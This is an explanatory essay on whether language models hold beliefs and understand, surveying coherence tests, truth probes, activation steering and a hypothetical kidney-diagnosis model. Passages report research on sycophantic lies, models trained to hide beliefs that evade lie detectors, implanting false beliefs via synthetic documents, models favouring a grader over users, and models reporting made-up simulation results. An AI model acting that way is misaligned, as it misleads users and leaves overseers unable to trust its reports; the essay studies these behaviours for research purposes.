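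In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted answers to a kind of question they had not used to fit their model. For example, they fitted it on thresholds and costs, then predicted bets. They also fitted it on two domains and predicted the third, and then changed the domain and the kind of question together. For the strongest AI models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. For weaker ones, the predictions got considerably worse. This is the study's most impressive result, because an ordinary statistical predictor, trained only to match prompts with answers, would have had no examples of the new kind of question to learn from.

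### A worked prediction

For these new questions, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here Pr(act) is the probability that the model takes the action, such as ordering a kidney test, and τ is the threshold that its instructions imply. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is one half. α is the model's general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply its behaviour changes as z passes the threshold.

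Suppose C's answers about the patient imply that z = 0.4, and that α = 0 and β = 4. The doctors tell C to order the test if the probability of disease is at least τ = 1/3. Then logit(z) = ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.405 and logit(τ) = ln(0.5) ≈ −0.693. The difference is about 0.288, and multiplying by 4 gives 1.151. Converting this back to a probability gives 1/(1 + e^−1.151) ≈ 0.76, so we would expect C to order the test about three times in four.

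If the doctors raise the threshold to one half, logit(τ) is 0 and the result is 4 × (−0.405) ≈ −1.622, which is a probability of about 0.16. (The highest threshold in the actual study was one third, so this second prediction goes beyond the range that Smolin and Wilder tested.)

A perfectly consistent decision-maker would order the test every time in the first case and never in the second. C gets closer to this as β increases. With β = 1, C would order the test with probability 0.57 in the first case and 0.40 in the second, so its degree of belief would make little difference to what it did. Smolin and Wilder found that the stronger a model was, the closer it came to acting on a sharp threshold.

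### What incoherent answers look like

Suppose instead that C gives the patient a 40% chance of having the disease and accepts a bet that wins two points or loses one. It then refuses a bet on the same patient that wins nineteen points or loses one, which is plainly better. It orders the test when the threshold is one third but not when the threshold is 10%. No single z fits these answers well. One such slip could be noise, which the formula allows for, but if C did this with hundreds of patients, we could not infer a meaningful degree of belief. Other incoherence shows up only when we compare patients. For example, C might consistently report a higher probability for one man than for another, yet recommend screening only for the second.

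A steady bias is less damaging. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't framed as a bet. This bias had largely disappeared in the strongest models. An observer who knows about the bias can allow for it, as we do with a friend who dislikes gambling. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models can still be usefully described as having degrees of belief, though these may not be probabilities.

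Decisions also depend on what a system wants. If C recommends screening for almost everyone, it may think that many of them are ill, or it may consider missing a case very bad. Telling C how bad each kind of error is should distinguish these explanations, but only if C adopts those values. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models tended to rely on their own preferences instead of the ones the user had specified.

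### Studies that found incoherence

We can also look for incoherence by checking whether a model's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Suppose C gives a 0.6 probability in one conversation that the patient has kidney disease, and a 0.5 probability in another that he doesn't. A bookmaker could sell C a ticket for each outcome at those prices, each paying £1 if it comes true. C would spend £1.10 and get back exactly £1, whether or not the patient has the disease. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book", and a bookmaker can make one only against probabilities that break the laws.

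Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books in three models' forecasts of political, economic and other events. When they asked about related events in separate chats, almost every model broke each of the three rules they checked in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the same questions in a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 in one out of 30. So the models seem able to apply the rules when their earlier answers are in the same chat, but nothing keeps their answers consistent from one chat to the next.

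Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models about stock returns, with each question in its own session. One especially bad set of answers gave a probability of 0.8167 that a return would fall in a certain range, but 0.4000 and 0.3833 for the two halves of that range, which add up to only 0.7833. They measured incoherence by the profit a bookmaker could guarantee per unit staked, which ranged from about 0.2% for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could make incoherence ten times worse, which is a concern in medicine because patients' records are full of details that don't matter to a given diagnosis.

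Andrews and Sarkar point out that coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. For example, a doctor who is certain that every patient has kidney disease has perfectly coherent probabilities. In their results, though, more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

Other studies compared what models say with how they bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers. Only GPT-4o's odds were significantly related to its stated confidence, and when the question was shorter, it gave even odds 81% of the time. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, November 2025) reported that models in a betting market often didn't bet in the direction of their own probabilities. After new evidence, some models gave probabilities that differed by up to 30% on average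 from what their earlier ones implied. Even models that were accurate on the task had these problems.

Of these studies, the closest to C's situation is a medical one, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026). Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave models clinical evidence about a patient, asked for the probability of a condition, and asked for a diagnostic decision in a separate conversation. If the probability sums up everything relevant that the model got from the evidence, the decision should tell someone who knows the probability nothing more about the patient's health. In all sixteen combinations of model and medical task, the decision did carry extra information, so the stated probabilities left out something relevant that the models had got from the evidence. The gap was fairly small for the stronger models. Using the decision along with the probability reduced the error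 in predicting the patient's condition by an average of about 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting.

Stronger models are more coherent, though not on every measure. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models updated more closely in line with Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Much of the recent improvement seems to come from letting models reason at length before they answer. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented proteins to classify from a series of experiments. Without reasoning, the models updated their probabilities badly even when the problem had an exact solution, but newer models got the probabilities almost exactly right when they reasoned first. Harder versions required a computer simulation, and models that couldn't run one sometimes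 reported made-up results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it wrote a proper simulation and did about as well as an ideal reasoner.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probabilities fitted together when they split a case into possibilities, and no model was consistently best. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do well on this test. Perfect coherence may not always be desirable, however. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, found that models' rules of thumb often led to better results than exact Bayesian calculation from the models' own probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities were poor.

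People's probabilities are incoherent too, and we still think people have beliefs. So incoherence weakens the case for belief by degree, with greater incoherence weakening it more. The older betting results are good evidence that we should test a model's stated confidence before trusting it, but the 2026 results are a better guide to what strong models do now, at least in short tasks built around a yes-or-no question.

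### Whose belief it is

If C's answers are coherent within each chat but conflict between chats, it is unclear what has the beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman argue that each conversation is roughly its own agent, which fits these findings well. But all of C's conversations use the same weights, so we would expect them to have much in common.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's stated probability depends on the reasoning before it. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about a case without asking for a number. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case, then continued each one five separate times, asking for a probability each time. If a model had one fixed degree of belief about the case, its answers wouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning came first. But differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers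 about a given case.

They also tried to predict a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from its answers after another. This worked to some extent, but predictions were generally better when both sets of answers followed the same piece of reasoning. So two copies of C could believe the same thing about a patient to different degrees just because they reasoned differently. A doctor who asks only once gets one copy's view, so it would be sensible to start several fresh conversations and compare the answers.

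Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), argues that we talk to a virtual entity, which he calls a thread, tied to the memory of a conversation. He credits it with "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea of a thread with an online shopping basket. Computers in several places may run the basket, but the customer still deals with one basket that keeps its contents.

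*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the alternatives, the model and the hardware. The model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits it. He rejects the hardware because a conversation can move from a server in New York to one in Texas, while each server handles many other conversations.

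Beckmann and Butlin disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a company switches models mid-conversation. On the thread view, the same entity continues. Beckmann and Butlin think a new one probably takes over, because the new model can't use the old one's stored activations and has to construct its own from the text. If a different model replaces C after C has diagnosed kidney disease, the new model can read the diagnosis, but anything C worked out and didn't write down is lost. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer what they call the virtual instance, one model running on one conversation.

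They also propose two views based on personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant that developers train it to be. On the first, a conversation that shifts from one persona to another contains two minds in succession. On the second, a single mind includes every conversation in which a given model has the same persona. The second view has the strange consequence that one mind believes both P and not-P if two users convince the same persona of conflicting things in separate conversations. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person having different beliefs at different times because of different experiences.

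In a small experiment, researchers found some evidence that a persona carries over from earlier parts of a conversation. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then kept the text the same and altered only the stored activations from its earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. This time it called itself a language model all ten times.

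Some philosophers think that none of these candidates has a mind. Keeling and Street (2026) describe Jonathan Birch's view that the character in a chat is only the user's projection, partly because several copies of a model may produce the character's replies. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the steps of a conversation are connected by much more than the transcript, because the model uses activations from all the previous tokens to produce each new one.

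For a hospital, it may be enough to say which entity a test is about. A test of whether C will give the same diagnosis tomorrow is about many conversations, while a test of whether C is misleading a doctor now is about only the current one.

### How a good result can mislead

If someone told C to play a doctor who thinks kidney disease is wildly overdiagnosed, C might report a low probability, decline the bets and advise against screening, all of which fit z = 0.03. The test would find a coherent degree of belief, but that belief might only be part of the role. Beckmann and Butlin cite a 2026 experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact.

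The audience can also affect what a model says. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that debating models expressed with their private reasoning, and found the biggest mismatch when the models' bets were public. A tester can remove the role or the audience and see whether z changes. Deliberate deception is harder to detect, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their test wouldn't rule it out.

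Memorised answers cause a different problem. If C's training data included a textbook case matching this patient's, C could give the right diagnosis without being able to use it for much else. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) proposes also asking about neighbouring facts, because a model with a structured belief should get those right too. A tester could remove the diabetes from the patient's record or change his age, and see whether the probability moves in a sensible direction. The invented proteins that Filbry and colleagues used are another solution, because no training text could have contained the answers.

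Even sixteen questions may cover too little, because they all concern how likely one thing is and whether to act on it. C could answer them perfectly and then recommend ibuprofen to the same patient, which would be a serious failure for belief*. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), an earlier behavioural study, found fairly consistent beliefs in some models but conceded that this is evidence of belief only if one accepts question-answering as the measure. Smolin and Wilder likewise say researchers still need to try their method on tasks other than single decisions.

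Finally, z is a number that fits the answers, and there may be nothing inside the network that corresponds to it. Every kidney prompt included the patient's age. A program could ignore everything else and answer "likely", "screen" and "accept" more often the older the patient was. One number would then predict all its answers very well, but that number would only measure the patient's age. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have found an inner state. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs, and they warn against assuming that models form beliefs the way people do.

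*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which the model has to pick a secret item from a list, keep to it, and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The model could give answers that never contradict one another even while the item it has "in mind" changes, and a player who sees only the answers could not tell.

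## Looking for belief inside the network

If belief requires an inner state that represents the world, then finding out whether C has beliefs means examining its activations, not just its answers. Researchers who have a model's weights can easily record every activation, but it is harder to say what a pattern of activations would have to do to count as a belief.

### Four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein look for what they call an internal representation of truth. This is a way for the model to tag a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and to use the tag in working out what to output. They give four criteria for such a representation:

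- accuracy: what we read from it is mostly true, on subjects where the model ought to know the answers;
- coherence: it roughly obeys the laws of logic or probability, covers combinations of sentences, and stays the same when we reword a sentence;
- uniformity: the same method of reading it works on different subjects, such as cities, numbers and diseases;
- use: the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to produce its output.

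Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. We start by assuming the speaker is right about whether it is raining, and only later work out which strange opinions they hold. Reasonable belief might be a fairer requirement than true belief, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model could reasonably believe after training on most of the internet.

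None of the criteria is enough alone. To measure accuracy, researchers need sentences that everyone agrees are true or false, and on those sentences truth coincides with many other properties. A pattern that represented "scientists accept this" would score as well as one that represented "this is true", and it could be fairly coherent. Uniformity isn't enough because a pattern that registers whether a sentence contains the word "not" could work the same way on every subject. And models use many representations that have nothing to do with belief. For example, a model predicts "are" rather than "is" after the word "People" because it represents the noun as plural.

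All four criteria come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief. Uniformity also depends on the tools available. Suppose a model stores its truth estimates for simple sentences in one layer and for complicated sentences in a later layer. A researcher who checks a single layer will find little uniformity, but one with a good theory of where to look might find a lot.

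### How a truth probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To build one for truth, they collect sentences they can confidently label true or false. They run each sentence through the model and record the last token's activations at one layer, because only the last token can carry information about the whole sentence. These activations are the probe's only input.

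The simplest probe computes a weighted sum s of the activations, as a unit in the network does, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−s). Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the labels. Suppose each sentence had only two activations, and training had given them weights of 2 and −1. "Diabetes can damage the kidneys" produces activations of 1.2 and 0.4, so the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 and the probe outputs 0.88. "The kidneys pump blood" produces −0.9 and 0.7, so the sum is −2.5 and the probe outputs 0.08.

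A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but the idea is the same. The probe's weights pick out a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction. The probe measures how far along it a sentence's activations lie. Researchers then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on, preferably about other subjects. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random true sentence above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gets nearly every pair the wrong way round scores near 0.

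### Early probes and how they failed

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell (2023) trained probes on labelled sentences about five subjects, such as animals and companies, and tested them on a sixth, with quite good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on Meta's LLaMA 30B and got 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. New probes trained on the original facts and hundreds of negated sentences about companies reached only 53–60% on the negated facts, so both sets of probes had picked up on something other than truth.

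A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 avoids labels altogether. It uses pairs of sentences, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1. If p and q are the two outputs, the training procedure minimises

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalises incoherence. The second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything, but it also pushes the outputs to extremes. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of only 0.0001. So we can't use even a successful probe of this kind to measure how confident the model is.

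Burns and colleagues often got accuracy above 80%, slightly better than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model might represent a sentence as true while outputting that it was false. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences and their negations, accuracy was only 50–57%. At the model's last layer, the probes gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one. They had learned to detect the word "not", which gives a low loss because the probabilities for a sentence and its negation are coherent.

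A better set of sentence pairs might rule out this mistake, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence could never single out truth. The probability that a sentence is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. The same is true of any other property. A probe could therefore satisfy the formula while tracking common opinion, and we would get the wrong answer on the questions where we most want to know what the model thinks.

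### Whether one truth direction works everywhere

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark presented the most influential evidence for truth directions. Their simple probes worked across several topics and sentence structures, although the direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Later results have been more encouraging about negation but less encouraging about almost everything else.

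*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes on Mistral 7B transferred to negated sentences on four topics but barely did so on a fifth, general facts. Probes also tended to do better on more capable models. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found out more about why negation causes trouble by training a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on other sentences of that kind. But between layers 4 and 10 it had an AUROC of about 0 on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers it worked on both. It seems that the early layers register whether the place and country match, and the model takes account of "not" later. (This can't be the whole explanation of Levinstein and Herrmann's failures,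 because they used late layers.)

Harder judgements are a bigger problem. Poulis and colleagues tested statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", each followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities got an AUROC of 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on five-city lists got 0.82. So the information was there, but in a different direction. A diagnosis involves weighing several findings, which is probably more like counting cities than remembering where Paris is, so we shouldn't expect a probe trained on textbook facts to work on C's opinion of a patient.

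The wording of the prompt can also change the truth direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the direction became almost perpendicular to the original. But adding the question sometimes helped probes generalize. A probe trained on sums with two operations did poorly on simple facts without the question but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. The four models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

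In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others, but they could hardly detect sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To test for these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a certain answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer.

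A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each of them, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality, some shared by all the subjects and some specific to one. They also found that the second phase of training moves sycophancy away from the other kinds. In the 70B model, probes trained on the other kinds had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy before that phase and 0.62 after it.

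Some of these switches may not have been lies. If a kidney specialist tells C that the patient is healthy, that is evidence, and C might reasonably change its mind. A probe that then read "healthy" would be correct about C's belief. To show that C was only being agreeable, we would need some sign that it still held the old view, such as continued warnings against ibuprofen.

Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to solve this problem with 13 models known to believe the opposite of what they said. Each had been trained to hide a belief, which its written reasoning confirmed. When prompts told models to lie, probes and other detectors had worked better on more capable models. On the 13 models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest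 answers. It did well partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. Cooney concludes that existing lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception, because a model can hide a great deal without asserting anything false, as Anthropic points out on its Alignment Science Blog.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

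Levinstein and Herrmann use the example of an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market to illustrate how information can be read from a system that doesn't use it. His nephew makes excellent forecasts by predicting the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts depend entirely on information from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares. A probe may be like the nephew. It is trained for accuracy, so it will extract any useful information from the activations, whether or not the model uses it.

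To test whether a model uses a direction that separates true statements from false ones, researchers intervene by changing its activations and seeing what happens to the output. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, then shifted its activations along such a direction from the "true" side to the "false" side. If this systematically makes the model answer "False", the model is probably using that direction.

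This is good evidence about true-or-false questions, but a belief should affect more than the answers to such questions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take on a rainy walk, and shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, its representation was guiding its advice. It is generally hard to predict how such a shift should change a model's behavior, because deceiving a user requires true beliefs as much as being honest does.

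Ying and colleagues found that a direction can accurately indicate truth without steering the model toward true answers. They shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions and measured the change in the ratio of the probability of right answers to that of wrong answers on factual questions. Shifts along most subject-specific directions raised this ratio, but the average improvement was only about 5%. Shifting along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. So the direction that is best for monitoring many subjects may not be one that the model uses to answer questions. One explanation is that the probe constructs this direction by combining several narrower ones, and only those affect the output.

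*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects from a different method. The researchers gave models a question the models could already answer, along with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York according to Encyclopaedia Britannica. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer. The researchers took activations from many points in its reasoning and inserted each one in place of the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model continued by talking about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point in the reasoning.

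Their measure is the share of points where one answer is present minus the share for the other. For example, if Paris were present at 70% of the points and New York at 25%, the score would be 0.45. That was the median for Google's Gemma 3 27B when nobody had made a false claim. The score fell to −0.22 when the prompt attributed the claim to an anonymous Reddit post, and to −0.40 when it attributed the claim to Britannica. When the prompt only mentioned that New York is a city, the score was 0.34, so Gemma was responding to the claim and its source as well as to the words.

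The researchers then repeatedly added an activation that encoded the model's rejected answer while the model reasoned. In 67–85% of cases, depending on the model, task and answer, this shifted the relative scores of the two answers in the intended direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. Any shift counted, however small, so many may not have changed the answer. But the intervention could also flip the answer when the written reasoning stayed exactly the same, and adding noise or unrelated activations had no similar effect.

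They also found signs that models can monitor these states. After seeing examples, Gemma and Llama could classify the strength of an answer in their own activations as low, medium or high with 42–54% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. Each was better at predicting its own states than the other model's. The researchers say they need to study the mechanism further to confirm that the models are monitoring themselves.

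The study is strong on use, but its standard for belief is lower than Herrmann and Levinstein's. It counts any representation that emerges in response to the input and guides the model, even if the model doesn't hold anything to be true. "Kidney disease" might be present throughout C's reasoning because C believes the diagnosis, or because C is arguing against it at length. Averaging over all the reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The method also compares only two answers, works poorly when they are closely related, and misses anything the model can't put into words.

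### Implanting a false belief

Testing a model for belief is hard largely because nobody knows in advance what it believes. Researchers can get around this by giving it a belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to convince Llama 3.3 70B of 24 false claims, for example that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used three methods: a persuasive prompt, an edit to the weights most closely connected with the fact, and synthetic document finetuning. The last method trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

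The researchers tested how far the belief spread by giving the models tasks where it mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a bakery, or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or by having another model argue against it for four turns.

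Editing the weights worked badly throughout. Prompted models used the false claim in their tasks but often dropped it when challenged, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes argued back. When Slocum and colleagues made Qwen 3 32B reason for longer about its implanted beliefs, it rarely abandoned them. One reasoning trace included the common advice of 350°F but still settled on 450°F.

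The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. One model was taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. Such a model passes some tests for belief and fails others, so it seems best to say that it only partly believes the claim.

Ordinary truth probes were misleading here. They classified most of the false claims as true in both the prompted models and the models trained on documents, even though the prompted models often abandoned the claims under pressure. So a probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation. If someone tells C to assume that the patient's kidneys are fine, a probe might indicate that they are healthy even if C has no lasting belief about them. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a belief-like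 state has to be over time, but stability matters a good deal for this purpose.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 true claims and 20 false ones, and searched for any direction that would separate false claims from true ones, including on topics the probe hadn't seen. They found one that exposed most of the false claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every false claim about events after the model's training data ended. This test couldn't distinguish those false beliefs from real knowledge. Exposing a false claim is weaker evidence that the model disbelieves it, because the probe was partly responding to how "normal" a text seemed, and the invented documents used more words expressing surprise.

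### Using implanted beliefs to find out what drives a model

A model can behave well for the wrong reasons. For example, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Much of a language model's training uses a grader, which is a program or another model that scores its answers. The model might learn to do what its users want, or it might learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Its behavior would look the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what users want.

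Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated them by using the same kind of synthetic documents to teach a model that the grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, and then measuring whose preference it followed. Changing only the model's beliefs about the grader isn't enough. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the example of teaching a model that the grader prefers one way of writing a loop in computer code. If the model starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer them too.

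They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often, which is evidence that beliefs about the grader had come to influence the model's behavior more.

The same method could be used on C. Suppose C recommends a kidney test for nearly everyone. It might be trying to protect patients, or it might have learned that graders reward caution. The doctors could have one copy trained on documents in which graders favour testing and doctors favour restraint, and another on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy recommends what its graders favour, C's caution probably has little to do with the patients. The comparison would work only if the training had implanted these beliefs, so it would be sensible to check that first with tests like Slocum's.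 And since the method compares only behaviour, it wouldn't show where in the network the beliefs are.

### Scoring the kidney model

Suppose researchers have C's weights and want to know whether it believes P, that the patient has chronic kidney disease. They collect the records of several hundred other patients whose later tests settled the diagnosis. After each record they add "This patient has chronic kidney disease", and they train a probe on the activations at the end of the sentence. For our patient, the probe outputs 0.8. The table gives invented results from testing the probe on new patients.

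| Criterion | Test | Invented result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare ill and healthy patients of the same age | The probe rates the ill patient higher in 90% of pairs | High |
| Coherence | Negate the sentence, reword it, or join it to another | Readings for P and not-P add up to between 0.9 and 1.1; rewording changes them by 0.05 on average | High |
| Uniformity | Try the same probe on other diseases, and on records where a senior doctor has given the wrong diagnosis | 84% of pairs for other diseases, but 57% after a wrong diagnosis | Mixed |
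| Use | Shift the activations towards "false", and compare a random shift of the same size | C's stated probability falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and it warns against ibuprofen in 60% of replies instead of 95%; the random shift does almost nothing | Fairly high |

Comparing patients of the same age rules out the possibility that the probe has only found C's representation of age. The ibuprofen result is the most important evidence that C uses the representation, because it shows that the representation affects advice that doesn't mention the diagnosis. If only C's answer to "Is the patient ill?" had changed, the researchers might just have found the activations that make C output "yes".

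On these results, it would be reasonable to say that C has a belief-like representation of P when it reads an ordinary record, but not to rely on the probe once a senior doctor has called the kidneys healthy. That is when someone might most want to know whether C was hiding its real opinion. The researchers could add such examples to the training data, as Ying and colleagues did for sycophancy, but they couldn't be sure the new probe would work under other kinds of pressure they hadn't thought of.

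They should also examine the patients C misdiagnoses. A probe trained on the correct diagnoses might still be right about these patients, by picking up evidence in the activations that C fails to use. A probe that has found C's belief should be wrong about the same patients as C. The sixteen questions from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* would provide a separate estimate of C's degree of belief about each patient. If the probe's readings follow that estimate even when C is mistaken, the researchers have much better evidence that the probe is detecting C's belief and not just the patient's health.

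## Testing whether the system understands

A patient who trusts his doctor may firmly believe that he has chronic kidney disease without understanding why he has it. Similarly, C's answers and activations may show that it believes P, but whether it understands why P is true depends on what it can do with the reasons, and perhaps also on how it does it.

### Boyd's three conditions

Boyd's minimal account in *Group Understanding* sets three conditions for understanding why P is true, which he calls representation, getting it right and grasping.

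Representation means having P and the reasons for it in mind in some form. Boyd doesn't require that form to be belief, though it can be, so a person who doubts that C has beliefs can still ask whether it understands. Getting it right requires P to be true, and probably more. Boyd borrows the philosopher Stephen Grimm's idea that understanding mirrors the structure of the world. To understand why a dropped glass shattered, you have to represent how the fall, the hard floor and the brittleness of glass combined to break it. C would fall short if it correctly listed the patient's diabetes and kidney disease but represented the kidney disease as the cause of the diabetes.

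Researchers can test C for both conditions with probes and follow-up tests on the patient. Grasping how the reasons bear on P is harder to test, because philosophers disagree about what it involves. Boyd says only that his conditions are necessary, so a system might meet all three and still not understand.

### Three accounts of grasping

Alison Hills, in a 2015 paper, explains grasping as "cognitive control". On her account, a person who understands why P is true believes P, believes that Q is the reason why, and in the right circumstances can:

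- follow someone else's explanation of why P is true;
- explain why P is true in their own words;
- conclude from Q that P is true, or probably true;
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case from similar information;
- give Q as the explanation when told P;
- give the right explanation when told about a similar case.

Boyd takes her to require "some or all" of these abilities, so someone with four of them might still understand, but less well than someone with six.

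Kareem Khalifa's account is closer to scientific practice. He holds that grasping an explanation means being in a state that resembles scientific knowledge of it. Scientists gain this knowledge by considering several plausible explanations, comparing them, and forming beliefs based on the comparison. The resulting belief must also be safe, meaning that this way of forming it could not easily have led to a false one. If Doctor A settles on diabetes as the explanation after considering blood pressure, inherited disease and long-term painkiller use, she grasps the explanation better than a colleague who blames diabetes for everything, even if the colleague happens to be right in this case.

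Soazig Le Bihan offers a less demanding account, on which a person has some understanding of a phenomenon if they know how to navigate the possibilities associated with it, meaning the ways it can come about and the relations between them. In the kidney case, years of high blood sugar can damage the kidneys' filters, and so can years of high blood pressure. The two are related because damaged kidneys tend to raise blood pressure, which damages them further. The lowest of Le Bihan's three levels requires only knowing how one such set of dependencies produces the phenomenon. People can show this knowledge by answering questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, or by defending their view against a critic.

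### The argument that language models fail all three

DuVall's master's thesis, *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (Colorado State University, 2026), argues that language models can't understand anything on any of these accounts.

He nevertheless accepts that a model can follow an explanation, at least well enough to do some basic reasoning with the causes it mentions. He also accepts that a model can put an explanation in its own words, though he doesn't think this amounts to understanding. He denies that models have Hills's other four abilities because, he says, they only regurgitate the statistically likeliest explanation from those they have memorised. Applying Khalifa's account, he grants that a model can compare explanations, but not that it can weigh simplicity against scope or other virtues. Applying Le Bihan's account, he grants that a model can seemingly answer "what if"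 questions and can probably hold its ground against a critic. He says it still fails because it is "merely predicting a string of words" and not considering possible answers as a person would.

Part of this argument is about performance, which a tester can check. If C only repeats explanations from its training data, it should do badly on patients unlike any in that data. If C can't weigh explanatory virtues, it should struggle to choose sensibly between one disease that explains most of a patient's symptoms and two that together explain all of them.

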